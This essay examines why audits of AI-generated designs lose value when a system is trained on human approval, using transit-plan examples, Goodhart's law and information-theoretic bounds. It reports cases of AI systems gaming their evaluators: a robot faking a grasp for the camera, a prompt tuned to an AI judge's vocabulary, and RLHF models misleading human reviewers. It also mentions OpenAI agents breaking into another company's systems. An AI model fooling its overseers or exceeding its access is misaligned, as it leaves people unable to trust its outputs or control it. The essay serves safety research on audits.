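# Independent audits of AI-generated designs

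## Why a design that looks good may not be good

An independent audit of an AI-generated design is a check of the finished design by a judge whose mistakes played no part in producing it. "Design" here means any output that people intend to use or build, such as a transit plan, a program, a molecule or a proof. Independence matters because many AI systems learn from human judgement. People sometimes approve bad designs, and a system that learns from their approval can learn to produce bad designs along with good ones. If the same people inspect the results, or others who judge the way they do, they will tend to miss the same kinds of flaws.

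Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out this argument in a 2019 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI. In their example, engineers have built a very capable general-purpose AI system and want it to design a mass transit network for a new city. They are not certain they have solved the safety problems, but they are confident enough to try. They start in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where outputs have no real effects, and give the system data about an invented city. Then they give it data about much stranger invented cities to see whether it copes with unfamiliar inputs. The plans look reasonable every time, and they come with arguments, metrics and other evidence in their favour.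 The engineers must then decide whether to give the system the real city's data and build the network it designs.

Whether a design that looks good is actually good depends, in Kumar and Garrabrant's view, on whether the engineers built the system with a human model, meaning a learned representation of how people judge or behave. Nobody can tell this from the plans alone. If the system knows about transit but very little about people, a plan that convinces people probably does so because it is good. If the system also knows what convinces people, the plan may convince them because the system used that knowledge, even if the plan is bad.

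Suppose an AI designs a rail timetable in which trains meet at every interchange and passengers have two minutes to change. The map and the average journey times look excellent. But in service, one late train causes missed connections at a dozen stations, because the timetable has no slack. Most reviewers look at the map and the averages, though one who has run a railway might ask about slack.

### How approval gets into training

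Since 2019, learning from human approval has become a routine part of building large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the dominant way of fitting these models to human goals, and describes its simplest form in four steps. First, people rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Second, where several people ranked the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, which can score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher scores, using those scores as the training signal.

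The reward model exists mostly to save money. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it stands in for people, so that developers need human feedback less often. It learns from pairs. Say a person saw two answers to a prompt x and preferred y to y′. The reward model gives them scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′), and the usual training procedure adjusts it to reduce

−log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ),

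where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, this penalty is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher it falls to about 0.13, and if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower it rises to about 2.13. So the reward model learns to put the preferred answer on top. Nothing in the formula refers to whether y was the better answer, only to which answer the person picked.

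Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of reviewers' random mistakes, but not of mistakes that most reviewers share. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method from a statistical point of view, treats human preferences as noisy readings of a hidden reward. Random noise averages out, so a thousand ratings are better than ten. But if most reviewers never think about timetable slack, a thousand ratings will train the reward model, with great precision, to treat slack as unimportant. Developers can also refresh the reward model with ratings of the system's newest outputs, which corrects its mistakes about what people approve but not the mistakes people make when they approve. Removing the reward model does not solve the problem either. Some newer methods train on the preferences directly, and Coyne notes that nearly all of his analysis carries over to them.

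### Approval, quality and Goodhart's law

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to check whether they are getting it. Approval, such as saying "looks good to me" after an hour with the documents, is one of these procedures. A design's true quality is how well it serves what people want on reflection. Even a model that predicts with near-perfect accuracy whether people will approve a design may not predict its true quality.

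One could object that this treats "what people actually want" as something mysterious, since nobody observes it except through somebody's judgement. The objection is partly right, and how far depends on what the raters are for. Coyne argues that raters sometimes extend the developers' own opinions to cases the developers have no time for, sometimes supply evidence about a fact, and sometimes have a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how a system should behave. Where raters have authority, it is hard to see how they could be wrong. If a representative panel of residents wants the new city to have many stops close to home rather than fewer stops and faster trains, that may simply be the answer. But the panel's approval can't settle whether passengers will make their connections when a train is late. Real designs raise questions of both preference and fact,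 so the gap between approval and quality is wide in some parts of a design and absent in others.

The gap between looking good and being good matters more once a system optimises for looking good. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart's more careful version from 1975, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), says that an observed statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Two of the mechanisms the paper lists bear on the transit plan. The milder one, "regressional", arises whenever a measure correlates imperfectly with a goal. Someone who picks basketball players by height alone will, on average, get better players than chance would give, but not the best. The more serious one, "extremal", arises when hard optimisation moves designs outside the range where the correlation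 held. Reviewers' instincts about transit plans come from plans that human planners drew, and a powerful system may produce plans very unlike those.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to an exam. A student who studies the material gets a score that shows fairly well how much she knows. If another student prepares from past tests instead, his score reflects how good he is at passing tests, which is somewhat related to knowing the material, but less so as the score goes up. The material stands for what people actually want, the past tests for the human model, and the exam for the audit.

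### The argument and what it depends on

The argument starts from the modest claim that reviewers' approval doesn't always match a design's true quality. Training a system on approval tends to improve both, because reviewers like a transit plan mostly because it is decent, so the system learns a lot about transit. But where approval and quality differ, training rewards the plan that reviewers approve of over the better one. Auditors also judge by approval, so they repeat the error in the same cases where the system has learned something other than transit design.

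Kumar and Garrabrant consider why the system would learn too much about pleasing reviewers and too little about good design, rather than the reverse. Their answer is that humans judge the designs, and there is no separate measure of what people actually want. A good plan that looks bad loses points in training, and auditors reject it if it gets through anyway, but neither stage filters out a bad plan that looks good.

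Kumar and Garrabrant also consider the idea that people do not want to be fooled, and that a system with a really good model of people would know this and presumably avoid fooling them. They do not deny that this could happen, but they point out that the engineers would then be relying on the system to have learned this one preference correctly and acted on it, when the audit was supposed to check whether the system had learned correctly. Approval on the day of the review is also a poor training signal, because the reviewer becomes annoyed only three winters later, when the trains are running, and that annoyance affects training only if somebody feeds it back.

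None of this yet implies that the plans are bad. According to Kumar and Garrabrant, people should expect to be fooled to the extent that a good-looking bad design is easier to come up with than a good one. As an illustration with invented numbers, imagine a system that drafts plans and discards them until it reaches one that its model of the reviewers would approve. Out of every 100 drafts, three look right, of which two are good and one has a hidden flaw, so the system delivers a good plan two times in three. If convincing flawed plans were easier to write, and eight turned up for every two good ones, the same procedure with the same reviewers would deliver a good plan one time in five.

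If the system's model of the reviewers is accurate, every plan passes the audit in both versions, so the auditors cannot tell from the 100% pass rate which version they are in.

Good designs could also be easier to produce than designs that only look good. Faking a short proof that a competent reader checks line by line is about as hard as writing a real one, so the worry about being fooled mostly goes away. It seems much more serious for a railway whose flaws show up after years of service and whose reviewers have an afternoon. Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate the relative difficulty for transit or for anything else, and they say that their arguments are not meant to be decisive.

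El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse roughly the same condition mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They model a measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and prove that the effect on the goal of selecting for higher and higher M depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If the tail is long, very high scores can come mostly from ξ, and further optimisation becomes useless for the goal (which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form). In the transit example, a long tail means that errors that make a plan look far better than it is are not much rarer than brilliant plans.

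Their proofs assumed that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and works out a case where the largest discrepancies tend to occur with the smallest values of the goal. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls towards zero, its minimum, as the required score rises. A lighter tail makes it fall faster in this example, so heavier tails are not always worse when the discrepancy depends on the goal. These results apply to picking high scorers from a fixed distribution, and do not cover training, which also changes the distribution.

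### What a pass is worth

How much evidence a pass gives is separate from how good the designs are. A little arithmetic, again with invented numbers, shows the difference.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 transit plans are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good plans (their true-positive rate) and 20% of the bad ones (their false-positive rate). Then 270 good plans and 140 bad ones pass, so a plan that passes has a 66% chance of being good, up from 30% before review. The strength of this evidence is the ratio of the two rates, 90 to 20, or 4.5, which is called the likelihood ratio. A pass multiplies the odds that a plan is good by this ratio, raising them from 3:7 to 13.5:7.

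Now suppose the system trains on these reviewers' approval, and assume for now that the only effect is to make its bad plans more convincing, so that 80% of them pass. The reviewers then pass 270 good plans and 560 bad ones, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Although they work as carefully as before, their approval raises the chance that a plan is good only from 30% to 33%.

A system that learns from approval does learn about transit, so that picture of training is too pessimistic. If training also raises the share of good plans to half, then 450 good and 400 bad plans pass, and a plan that passes has a 53% chance of being good. The city is better off than it was at 33%, but the improvement came from the training. The audit only raised the figure from 50% to 53%.

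| | Good plans before the audit | Bad plans that pass | Good plans among those that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on approval | 30% | 20% | 66% | 4.5 |
| Bad plans become more convincing | 30% | 80% | 33% | 1.1 |
| Half the plans also become good | 50% | 80% | 53% | 1.1 |

Calling the audit "weak evidence" means that its likelihood ratio is close to 1, not that the design is bad. As a result, a city that builds a plan because it passed does better with the untrained designer (66%) than with the trained one (53%), even though the trained designer's plans are better on average. This happens because selecting plans by audit improves the untrained designer's results by more than training improves the trained designer's.

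The reviewers would have trouble noticing any of this from their own records, because a rising pass rate looks like progress whether or not the plans have improved. Their overall pass rate goes from 41% to 83% when the bad plans only become more convincing, and from 41% to 85% when half the plans really are good. Measuring the false-positive rate requires knowing which plans are bad from a source other than the reviewers' approval.

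A rejection keeps more of its value than a pass does. In the last row of the table, 50 good plans and 100 bad ones fail, so a failed plan has a 33% chance of being good, down from 50%. That is still a reason not to build it, and a reason to hold the audit even after training has made most of its passes unreliable.

Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term "benign Goodhart" for cases where selecting for higher scores yields better designs but weakens the correlation between score and goal. In their simplest version, the goal and the discrepancy between score and goal both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. They prove that as the required score rises, the expected value of the goal rises without limit, while the correlation between score and goal among the designs that qualify approaches zero. As a hypothetical example, let the goal have a variance of 4 and the discrepancy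 an independent variation with a variance of 1. Across all designs, score and goal correlate at 0.89. Among the top 1.3% of scores, the correlation is about 0.54, though the average design in that group is 2.3 standard deviations better than the overall average. The remaining designs are all good, but the score has become a poor guide to which of them is best, even though nobody has gamed it.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss of independence as an increase in the mutual information between a system's outputs and the judgement used to audit them. Mutual information measures how much one learns about one thing by knowing another, and they argue that it is higher here when the system has a human model. They add that a system with no human model has a milder version of the problem, because engineers who repair it after every failed audit end up favouring versions that pass. They recommended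 more practical research on safe systems that do without human models.

### Two things people mean by "independent"

In most public discussion, an independent auditor is someone who neither works for the company nor answers to it. This kind of independence was disputed in November 2026. OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, after a summer in which its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised the evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that access was limited, and that in many cases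 OpenAI could approve the research teams' members and choose which OpenAI staff they spoke to.

Other critics worry that auditors who work inside a company may grow too close to its staff. According to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, auditors with a desk and a badge make friends among the staff and then find it hard to criticise them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement invites "cultural capture."

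These worries are reasonable, but they concern whether an auditor who finds a flaw can and will report it, while the transit argument is about auditors who never find the flaw. An outside firm could have full access, no money from the developer and complete freedom to publish. If its reviewers spent an afternoon on the map and the average journey times, much as the original raters did, they would honestly approve the timetable with no slack. The firm would be independent only in the organisational sense. An employee of the developer, by contrast, could simulate a morning of late trains, with results that had never influenced the system's training. Her employer may pressure her to keep quiet, so she lacks the independence that Mother Jones asks for. But her test would not depend on the judgement that trained the system, and she would find the problem.

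The same kind of judge can easily end up both shaping a model's training and evaluating the result, without anyone intending it. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes hiring workers through outside platforms both for preference selection, which feeds training, and for safety evaluation. Even if different people do the two jobs, similar instructions and time limits might be enough to give them the same blind spots.

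AI assistants can also introduce shared blind spots into an audit. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers, Mother Jones reports. If agents like these learned from human ratings, they could also share errors with the systems under investigation, and the auditors' independence from OpenAI would not remove those errors.

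Of the four new assignments, Transluce's is the most relevant to shared errors. ITPro reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, and look for what they leave out. How much it finds will depend partly on the access it gets, but access alone won't ensure that its researchers notice what the people who wrote the evaluations overlooked.

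## Measuring what the outputs and the evaluator share

Kumar and Garrabrant treat higher mutual information between outputs and human judgement as a sign of a less independent audit. Working out the mutual information by hand in a small case suggests that their claim needs a correction.

Suppose an AI system advises 100 cities on whether to build a railway or a bus network. It recommends rail to 50 and buses to the other 50. A reviewer who has not seen the recommendations studies the same cities, and she also prefers rail in 50 and buses in 50. If her preferences were unrelated to the system's, each of the four possible combinations would come up in about 25 cities, so the two would agree about half the time. Suppose instead that both prefer rail in 40 cities, both prefer buses in 40, and they disagree in the other 20, ten each way.

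Write X for the system's recommendation and J for the reviewer's preference. Their mutual information is

I(X; J) = Σ P(x, j) log [ P(x, j) / ( P(x) P(j) ) ],

where P(x, j) is the share of cities with that combination, P(x) and P(j) are the shares of each answer taken separately, and the sum runs over the four combinations. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur by chance. For each kind of agreement that is 0.40 against 0.25, and for each kind of disagreement 0.10 against 0.25. With logarithms to base 2 the answer comes out in bits:

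2 × 0.40 × log₂ 1.6 + 2 × 0.10 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28 bits.

A fair coin toss carries one bit, so knowing the recommendation removes a little over a quarter of the uncertainty about what the reviewer prefers. This reduction is 0.19 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, where one nat equals 1.44 bits.

### Why agreement alone misleads

Suppose rail is the better choice in half of the cities, and the system and the reviewer both get every city right. They agree 100 times out of 100, and their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common answers. By Kumar and Garrabrant's measure, this audit has almost no independence. But the two agree only because both are right about the cities, and neither needs any information about the other.

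A system that has copied the reviewer's preferences, mistakes included, also reaches 1 bit. Say she is wrong about 20 cities, ten of each kind, and the system is wrong about the same 20. Mutual information cannot distinguish this pair from the perfect one. To separate them, take only the cities where rail is better, and ask how much the recommendation reveals about the reviewer's preference within that group. Then do the same for the cities where buses are better, and average the two results. This is conditional mutual information:

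I(X; J | Q) = Σ P(q) I(X; J | Q = q),

where Q is the better option for each city. For the perfect pair it is 0, because anyone who knows that rail is better already knows what both of them will answer. For the copying system it is 0.72 bits, because even among the rail cities its mistakes show exactly where the reviewer goes wrong.

For designs in general, the corresponding quantity is

I(outputs; evaluator | true quality),

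which measures how far the outputs depend on the evaluator's errors among designs of the same true quality. Kumar and Garrabrant do not write it this way. The conditional form is a refinement made here, and it has not been through anyone's review.

The table below adds two more cases. In every case the reviewer passes a recommendation if it matches her own preference.

| | Right before the audit | Share that pass | Right among those that pass | Mutual information | The same, with the right answer fixed |
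|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Each wrong in 20 cities, independently | 80% | 68% | 94% | 0.10 bits | 0 |
| Both wrong in the same 20 cities | 80% | 100% | 80% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| System wrong in 20, reviewer tosses a coin | 80% | 50% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The audit improves on the system's own record only when the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the system's. Independence doesn't make her more accurate, but it means a wrong recommendation gets through only if she is also wrong about that city, which happens in about 4 cities out of 100.

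A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin shares no information with the system on either measure, but her approval is not evidence that a design is good. An audit needs an evaluator that is both independent and accurate, so a low figure for shared information is useful only with separate evidence that the evaluator can tell good designs from bad.

Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning holds up better than their measure, because it distinguishes knowledge of what is good from knowledge of what looks good. A standard identity keeps the two apart:

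I(X; J, Q) = I(X; Q) + I(X; J | Q).

The left side is the total information the outputs contain about the judge and the right answer together. The first term on the right is the information about the right answer, and the second is the information about the judge beyond that. The sum is 1 + 0 for the perfect system and 0.28 + 0.72 for the copying system. If two systems have learned the same amount about transit and one has also learned its reviewers' habits, the additional information will usually be in the second term, and the 2019 claim is then right. The claim is wrong when applied to systems that differ in how much they have learned about transit.

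The conditional form also answers the objection that a system needs information about people to pass any fair audit, since a design that serves people must reflect what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant grant much of this, because a transit network is for human use and it is hard even to state the task without modelling humans. But information about what people want on reflection counts towards true quality, so fixing quality leaves only information about how the judges go wrong, which a good design does not need.

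### How much overrating the shared information allows

A theorem from statistics limits the damage. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) studies researchers who look through their data before deciding which result to report. In one example, Alice has weight measurements for 1,000 people and the activity of 2,000 genes in their blood. She reports the gene whose activity correlates best with the change in weight. That correlation will tend to shrink when someone repeats the study, because a gene that ranks first out of 2,000 usually does so partly by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

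Picking the best-looking of many designs is the same kind of problem. Let Sᵢ be the evaluator's score for design i and qᵢ its true quality, and let T be the design that somebody chooses in the light of the scores. In these terms, Russo and Zou's bound is

| E[ S_T − q_T ] | ≤ σ √( 2 I(T; S) ).

The left side is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates (or underrates) the chosen design, where E is the average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. On the right, σ is the scale of the evaluator's errors, in the same units as the scores. If the errors are normally distributed, σ is their standard deviation. I(T; S) is the information, in nats, that the choice of design carries about the full list of scores.

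The bound rests on two assumptions. The evaluator's errors on each design must average to zero over the repetitions, so that a score is quality plus noise. The errors must also have light tails, meaning that very large ones are about as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or rarer. The formal condition is E[exp(λ(Sᵢ − qᵢ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. Errors on different designs may depend on each other, and the bound holds for any selection rule, even one that nobody can describe.

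To prove the bound, let Δᵢ be the change in design i's expected error on learning that it won. When errors have light tails, a shift of this size requires at least Δᵢ²/2σ² nats of information. Averaging over the possible winners gives E[Δ_T²] ≤ 2σ² I(T; S). The average of a set of numbers never exceeds the square root of their average square, so the bound follows.

In this setting the true qualities are the same in every repetition, so the choice can reveal only the errors in the scores. The I in the bound is therefore the conditional quantity from the table, with the chosen design as the output. If the qualities also vary, one can apply the bound separately for each set of qualities and average, which replaces I(T; S) with I(T; S | q).

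Russo and Zou count as noise whatever would change in a new sample of data. When their bound is applied to judges instead of genes, noise is whatever would change with a new judge from the same pool. If nobody in the pool thinks about slack in a timetable, every new judge overrates the same brittle timetable, and their shared opinion counts as the truth in the theorem. So this version of the bound limits the harm from the quirks of the particular judges a developer asked. It covers a shared blind spot only if the pool is wide enough for its opinions to average out to the right answer.

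The same reasoning extends to work in several stages. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews results in which limiting the information that early stages reveal limits the bias in later ones. These results are relevant to developers who repeatedly audit and repair a system.

### A thousand equally good designs

Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true quality of 0. A selector scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 and picks the highest score. Each design is equally likely to win, so the winner's identity carries log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information, and the bound is √(2 × 6.9) ≈ 3.7. The exact average for the largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2. The selector therefore overrates the winner by more than three standard deviations on average, even though the winner is no better than a design picked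 at random. Russo and Zou point out that the ratio of the bound to the exact average approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows.

Suppose an auditor now scores the winning design. If her errors are unrelated to the selector's, she won't overrate it on average, even if her scores are as noisy as his. The design came top because of his errors, and her error on it is no more likely to be in its favor than her error on any other design.

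If an auditor's errors correlate with the selector's at 0.6, her error on each design is 0.6 times his plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.8. On the winning design, his error averages 3.2 and the independent part of hers averages zero, so she overrates it by 0.6 × 3.2, or about 1.9. This can happen even if she is honest, hasn't seen his score and has never talked to him, because they may simply have had the same training.

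Suppose the auditor passes any design that she scores at 2 or more. On a design drawn at random from the thousand, her false-positive rate is 2.3% whatever her errors have in common with the selector's. On the winner it depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation of the auditor's errors with the selector's | Average overrating of the winner | Chance that she passes the winner |
|---|---|---|
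| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 96% |

A developer who tested these four auditors on randomly drawn designs would find them equally strict. They differ only on the design the city is considering building, which was selected through someone else's errors.

More auditors of the same kind would not help. The average of a hundred second opinions, each correlating at 0.6 with the selector, still overrates the winner by 1.9, only more consistently. The overlap also looks deceptively small when measured in bits. A correlation of 0.6 amounts to 0.22 nats per design, or about a third of a bit, by a formula that Russo and Zou give for normal variables.

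Choosing less greedily reduces overrating a little. If the selector picks at random from the ten highest-scored designs, Russo and Zou's bound falls from 3.7 to 3.0, and the actual overrating falls from 3.2 to about 2.7.

This example is so bleak because the designs do not differ in quality, so all the apparent differences are errors. If their true quality also varies, with the same standard deviation of 1 and independently of the errors, the winner's score is about 4.6 on average. The city then gets a design about 2.3 better than average, and the selector overrates it by the same amount. An independent auditor would report about 2.3 on average, while an auditor whose errors correlate at 0.6 with the selector's would report about 3.7.

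The selector's rating of the winner is even more trustworthy when one design is far better than the rest. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, only one of which had a real advantage, and found that the overrating fell as that advantage rose from 1 to 4 standard deviations. When a candidate is good enough to win almost regardless of the noise, winning is almost no evidence that noise raised its score, so even the selector rates it about right.

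Independence also doesn't always require a different person. In another of Russo and Zou's cases, researchers choose the biological marker that varies most between samples and then report its average level. Both figures come from the same data, but the sample variance and sample average of independent, normally distributed measurements are independent of each other, so the choice doesn't bias the report. A transit reviewer could likewise choose a plan by its map and then run the simulated morning of late trains herself, since her mistakes about the map need not affect the simulator's results.

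### From picking a design to training a designer

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that training a model on scores behaves much like picking the best of 1,000 finished designs. They measure how far training has moved a model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence K from the starting model. K is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives an output and the probability the starting model gives it. They prove that if true rewards across possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain in true reward is at most σ√(2K). They trace the square root to Russo and Zou.

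That limit applies to real improvement, but the same proof works with the evaluator's error in place of the reward if the errors have light tails across the starting model's outputs. Training can add at most σ√(2K) to the average overrating, where σ is now the spread of the errors across those outputs. This version does not need a pool of fresh judges, because the randomness comes from the designs. It applies even to a mistake that every judge makes, provided that the mistake affects some designs more than others.

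The simplest case is producing n drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a proof that this moves the output by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. For 1,000 drafts the limit is 5.9 nats, which caps overrating at 3.4, slightly closer to the true value of 3.2 than the first bound was.

K is also much easier to obtain than mutual information, because a developer can estimate it from probabilities that the two models already compute. If the starting model had no contact with the evaluator, K averaged over possible evaluators cannot be smaller than the mutual information between outputs and evaluator, so a small K guarantees a small overlap. This condition is doubtful for language models, because the starting model has usually been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and K measures only what further training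 added.

Aouad and colleagues add a second limit, which depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. In their model the true gain is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit on real improvement. The limit on overrating has no such stopping point and keeps rising with K. With 300,000 comparisons and p set to 1, its most generous value, the changeover comes at about 13 nats.

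They tested the predicted pattern on language models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for true quality, and smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Their formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results. They conclude that reward optimisation resembles choosing among independent normal variables by noisy comparisons, which is close to the example of the thousand designs. This is good evidence for the form of the law but weaker evidence about human judges, because the "truth" in the experiment was another reward model, and the smaller models may resemble it in ways that people's judgements do not resemble true quality.

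*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also considers distance and error size together. It compares a model optimised on a proxy reward with one optimised on the true reward, and proves that the gap between them depends on the proxy's mean square error and on how weakly training penalises distance from the starting model.

The distance training moves a system from its starting point is a poor guide to how much the evaluator overrates its designs. Wahi stresses that a long move may lead to designs the evaluator judges accurately, while a short one may lead to designs it overrates. Suppose that one in 100 of a system's drafts has a flaw that reviewers find attractive. Training the system to produce only drafts with that flaw moves it by log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, the same distance as training it to produce only designs as good as its best 1%.

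Wahi reports a case from production use that comes close to isolating the harmful kind of movement. An AI judge was checking the reasons a system gave when it identified defects. After an automated revision of the system's prompt adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, the share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. By that measure of quality, all of the improvement came from fitting the judge. This is a single incident, and Wahi does not present it as a controlled measurement.

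### What the measure leaves out

Russo and Zou's bound is an upper limit, and the actual overrating can be far lower. They describe a selection rule that uses the score of design 1 only to choose which of the other designs to report. With 1,000 designs, the choice carries about 6.9 nats of information about the scores, so the bound is again 3.7. But if the scores are independent, the reported design's own score did not affect its selection, and the overrating is 0. Similarly, an AI system could have a lot of information about its judges without using it to make its designs score higher than they deserve.

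They also prove a lower bound on the squared error of the top-scored design when the errors are independent with standard deviation 1. The bound is roughly I/8 − 2.5, where I is the information the choice carries in nats, so it stays below zero until I reaches about 20. That would take nearly half a billion equally likely candidates, so the bound is uninformative for a shortlist of any ordinary size.

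The ceiling is wrong if the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution. If they follow an exponential distribution, shifted to average zero, with the same standard deviation of 1, the selector overrates the best of 1,000 equal designs by about 6.5 instead of 3.2. With a million designs, it overrates the best by 13.4 instead of 4.9. Russo and Zou have a version of the bound for such cases, which grows in proportion to I rather than to its square root. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worry about long tails therefore applies to audits too, and a few dozen ordinary reviews are not enough to estimate the tail of a judge's errors.

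Mutual information also doesn't distinguish between a tendency to make the same mistakes and a tendency to make different ones. If the system and the reviewer in the 100-city example are each wrong about 20 cities, but never the same one, she passes 60 recommendations and all of them are right. That is a better result than when their mistakes were independent. The conditional figure is still 0.07 bits, because knowing where the system is wrong tells you where she is right. Training on her approval would push the system towards sharing her mistakes, so in practice a positive figure is a cause for concern, but the figure alone doesn't show that they share mistakes.

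This measure does not detect uniform leniency, because a constant carries no information and adds nothing to the total. A reviewer who adds two points to every otherwise accurate score still ranks the designs correctly, and Wahi notes that selecting by such a score does no harm. The same leniency does a lot of harm in an audit with a fixed pass mark, because designs that fall up to two points short will pass.

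The quantity is also hard to estimate for a large model. With 100 cities and two possible answers, one can estimate it by counting. Counting doesn't work for transit plans, because each contains thousands of numbers and no two are alike. One must also know how the plans would have differed under other evaluators, which in principle means retraining the system for each evaluator. Finally, conditioning on true quality requires already knowing what the audit is meant to find out.

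Measuring the correlation between two judges' errors is a more modest goal. It requires a set of designs whose quality is already known from other evidence, such as networks that have been running for ten years. Both judges score the original plans without knowing how they turned out, and the developer compares their errors. With 100 such plans and a measured correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. In the example of the thousand designs, this means that the auditor overrates the winner by between 1.5 and 2.3. Even this range assumes that the correlation found on ordinary plans also holds for the winner, and two engineers who disagree about most timetables may still both overrate the same exceptional one.

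## What training on human approval does to human checks

Researchers ran into this problem with real judges almost as soon as they began training on human approval. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on the choices of contractors, who watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help evaluators judge depth.

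The robot case is old, but it clearly shows an error that all the judges share. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, but an illusion of depth is not random, because everyone who watches through the same camera sees it. An auditor with the same footage would probably have passed the robot too, while a second camera would have exposed the illusion at once. The problem was easy to fix once the team knew about the illusion, but someone reviewing a long document or a program usually doesn't know where to look.

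### A test with paid evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a language model better at convincing people without making it better at its task (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025).

They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developers really want, in this case a correct answer or program. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is the automatic substitute for that verdict, such as a reward model's score. In the transit example, these are the true quality of the network, the reviewers' audit and the scores that trained the planner.

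A model can exploit its training reward without fooling anyone. An earlier summarising model, for instance, scored highly on an automatic measure with summaries that were barely readable. Wen and colleagues expected a model trained on imitations of human verdicts to do more harm, by also misleading human evaluators who had no part in its training.

Testing this required tasks with right answers that didn't depend on the evaluators. The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people without time limits had already settled which answer was right. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithm problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

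For reading, they tried two reward models. One imitated the verdicts of evaluators who had judged this kind of argument in an earlier study. The other learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the outputs of two models and choose the better one. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how their evaluators worked. The evaluators mostly wrote a few easy tests, 2.4 per program on average. They therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem during training.

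This crude rule stood in for human evaluators, and its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Human verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. If the rule and the evaluators shared nothing except some sensitivity to correctness, their verdicts could not correlate above 0.49, and two evaluators' verdicts would correlate at about 0.24 (0.49 squared). Some of the excess may come from nearly correct programs, which the rule and the evaluators would both tend to pass. The rest would be shared errors that existed before any training on approval.

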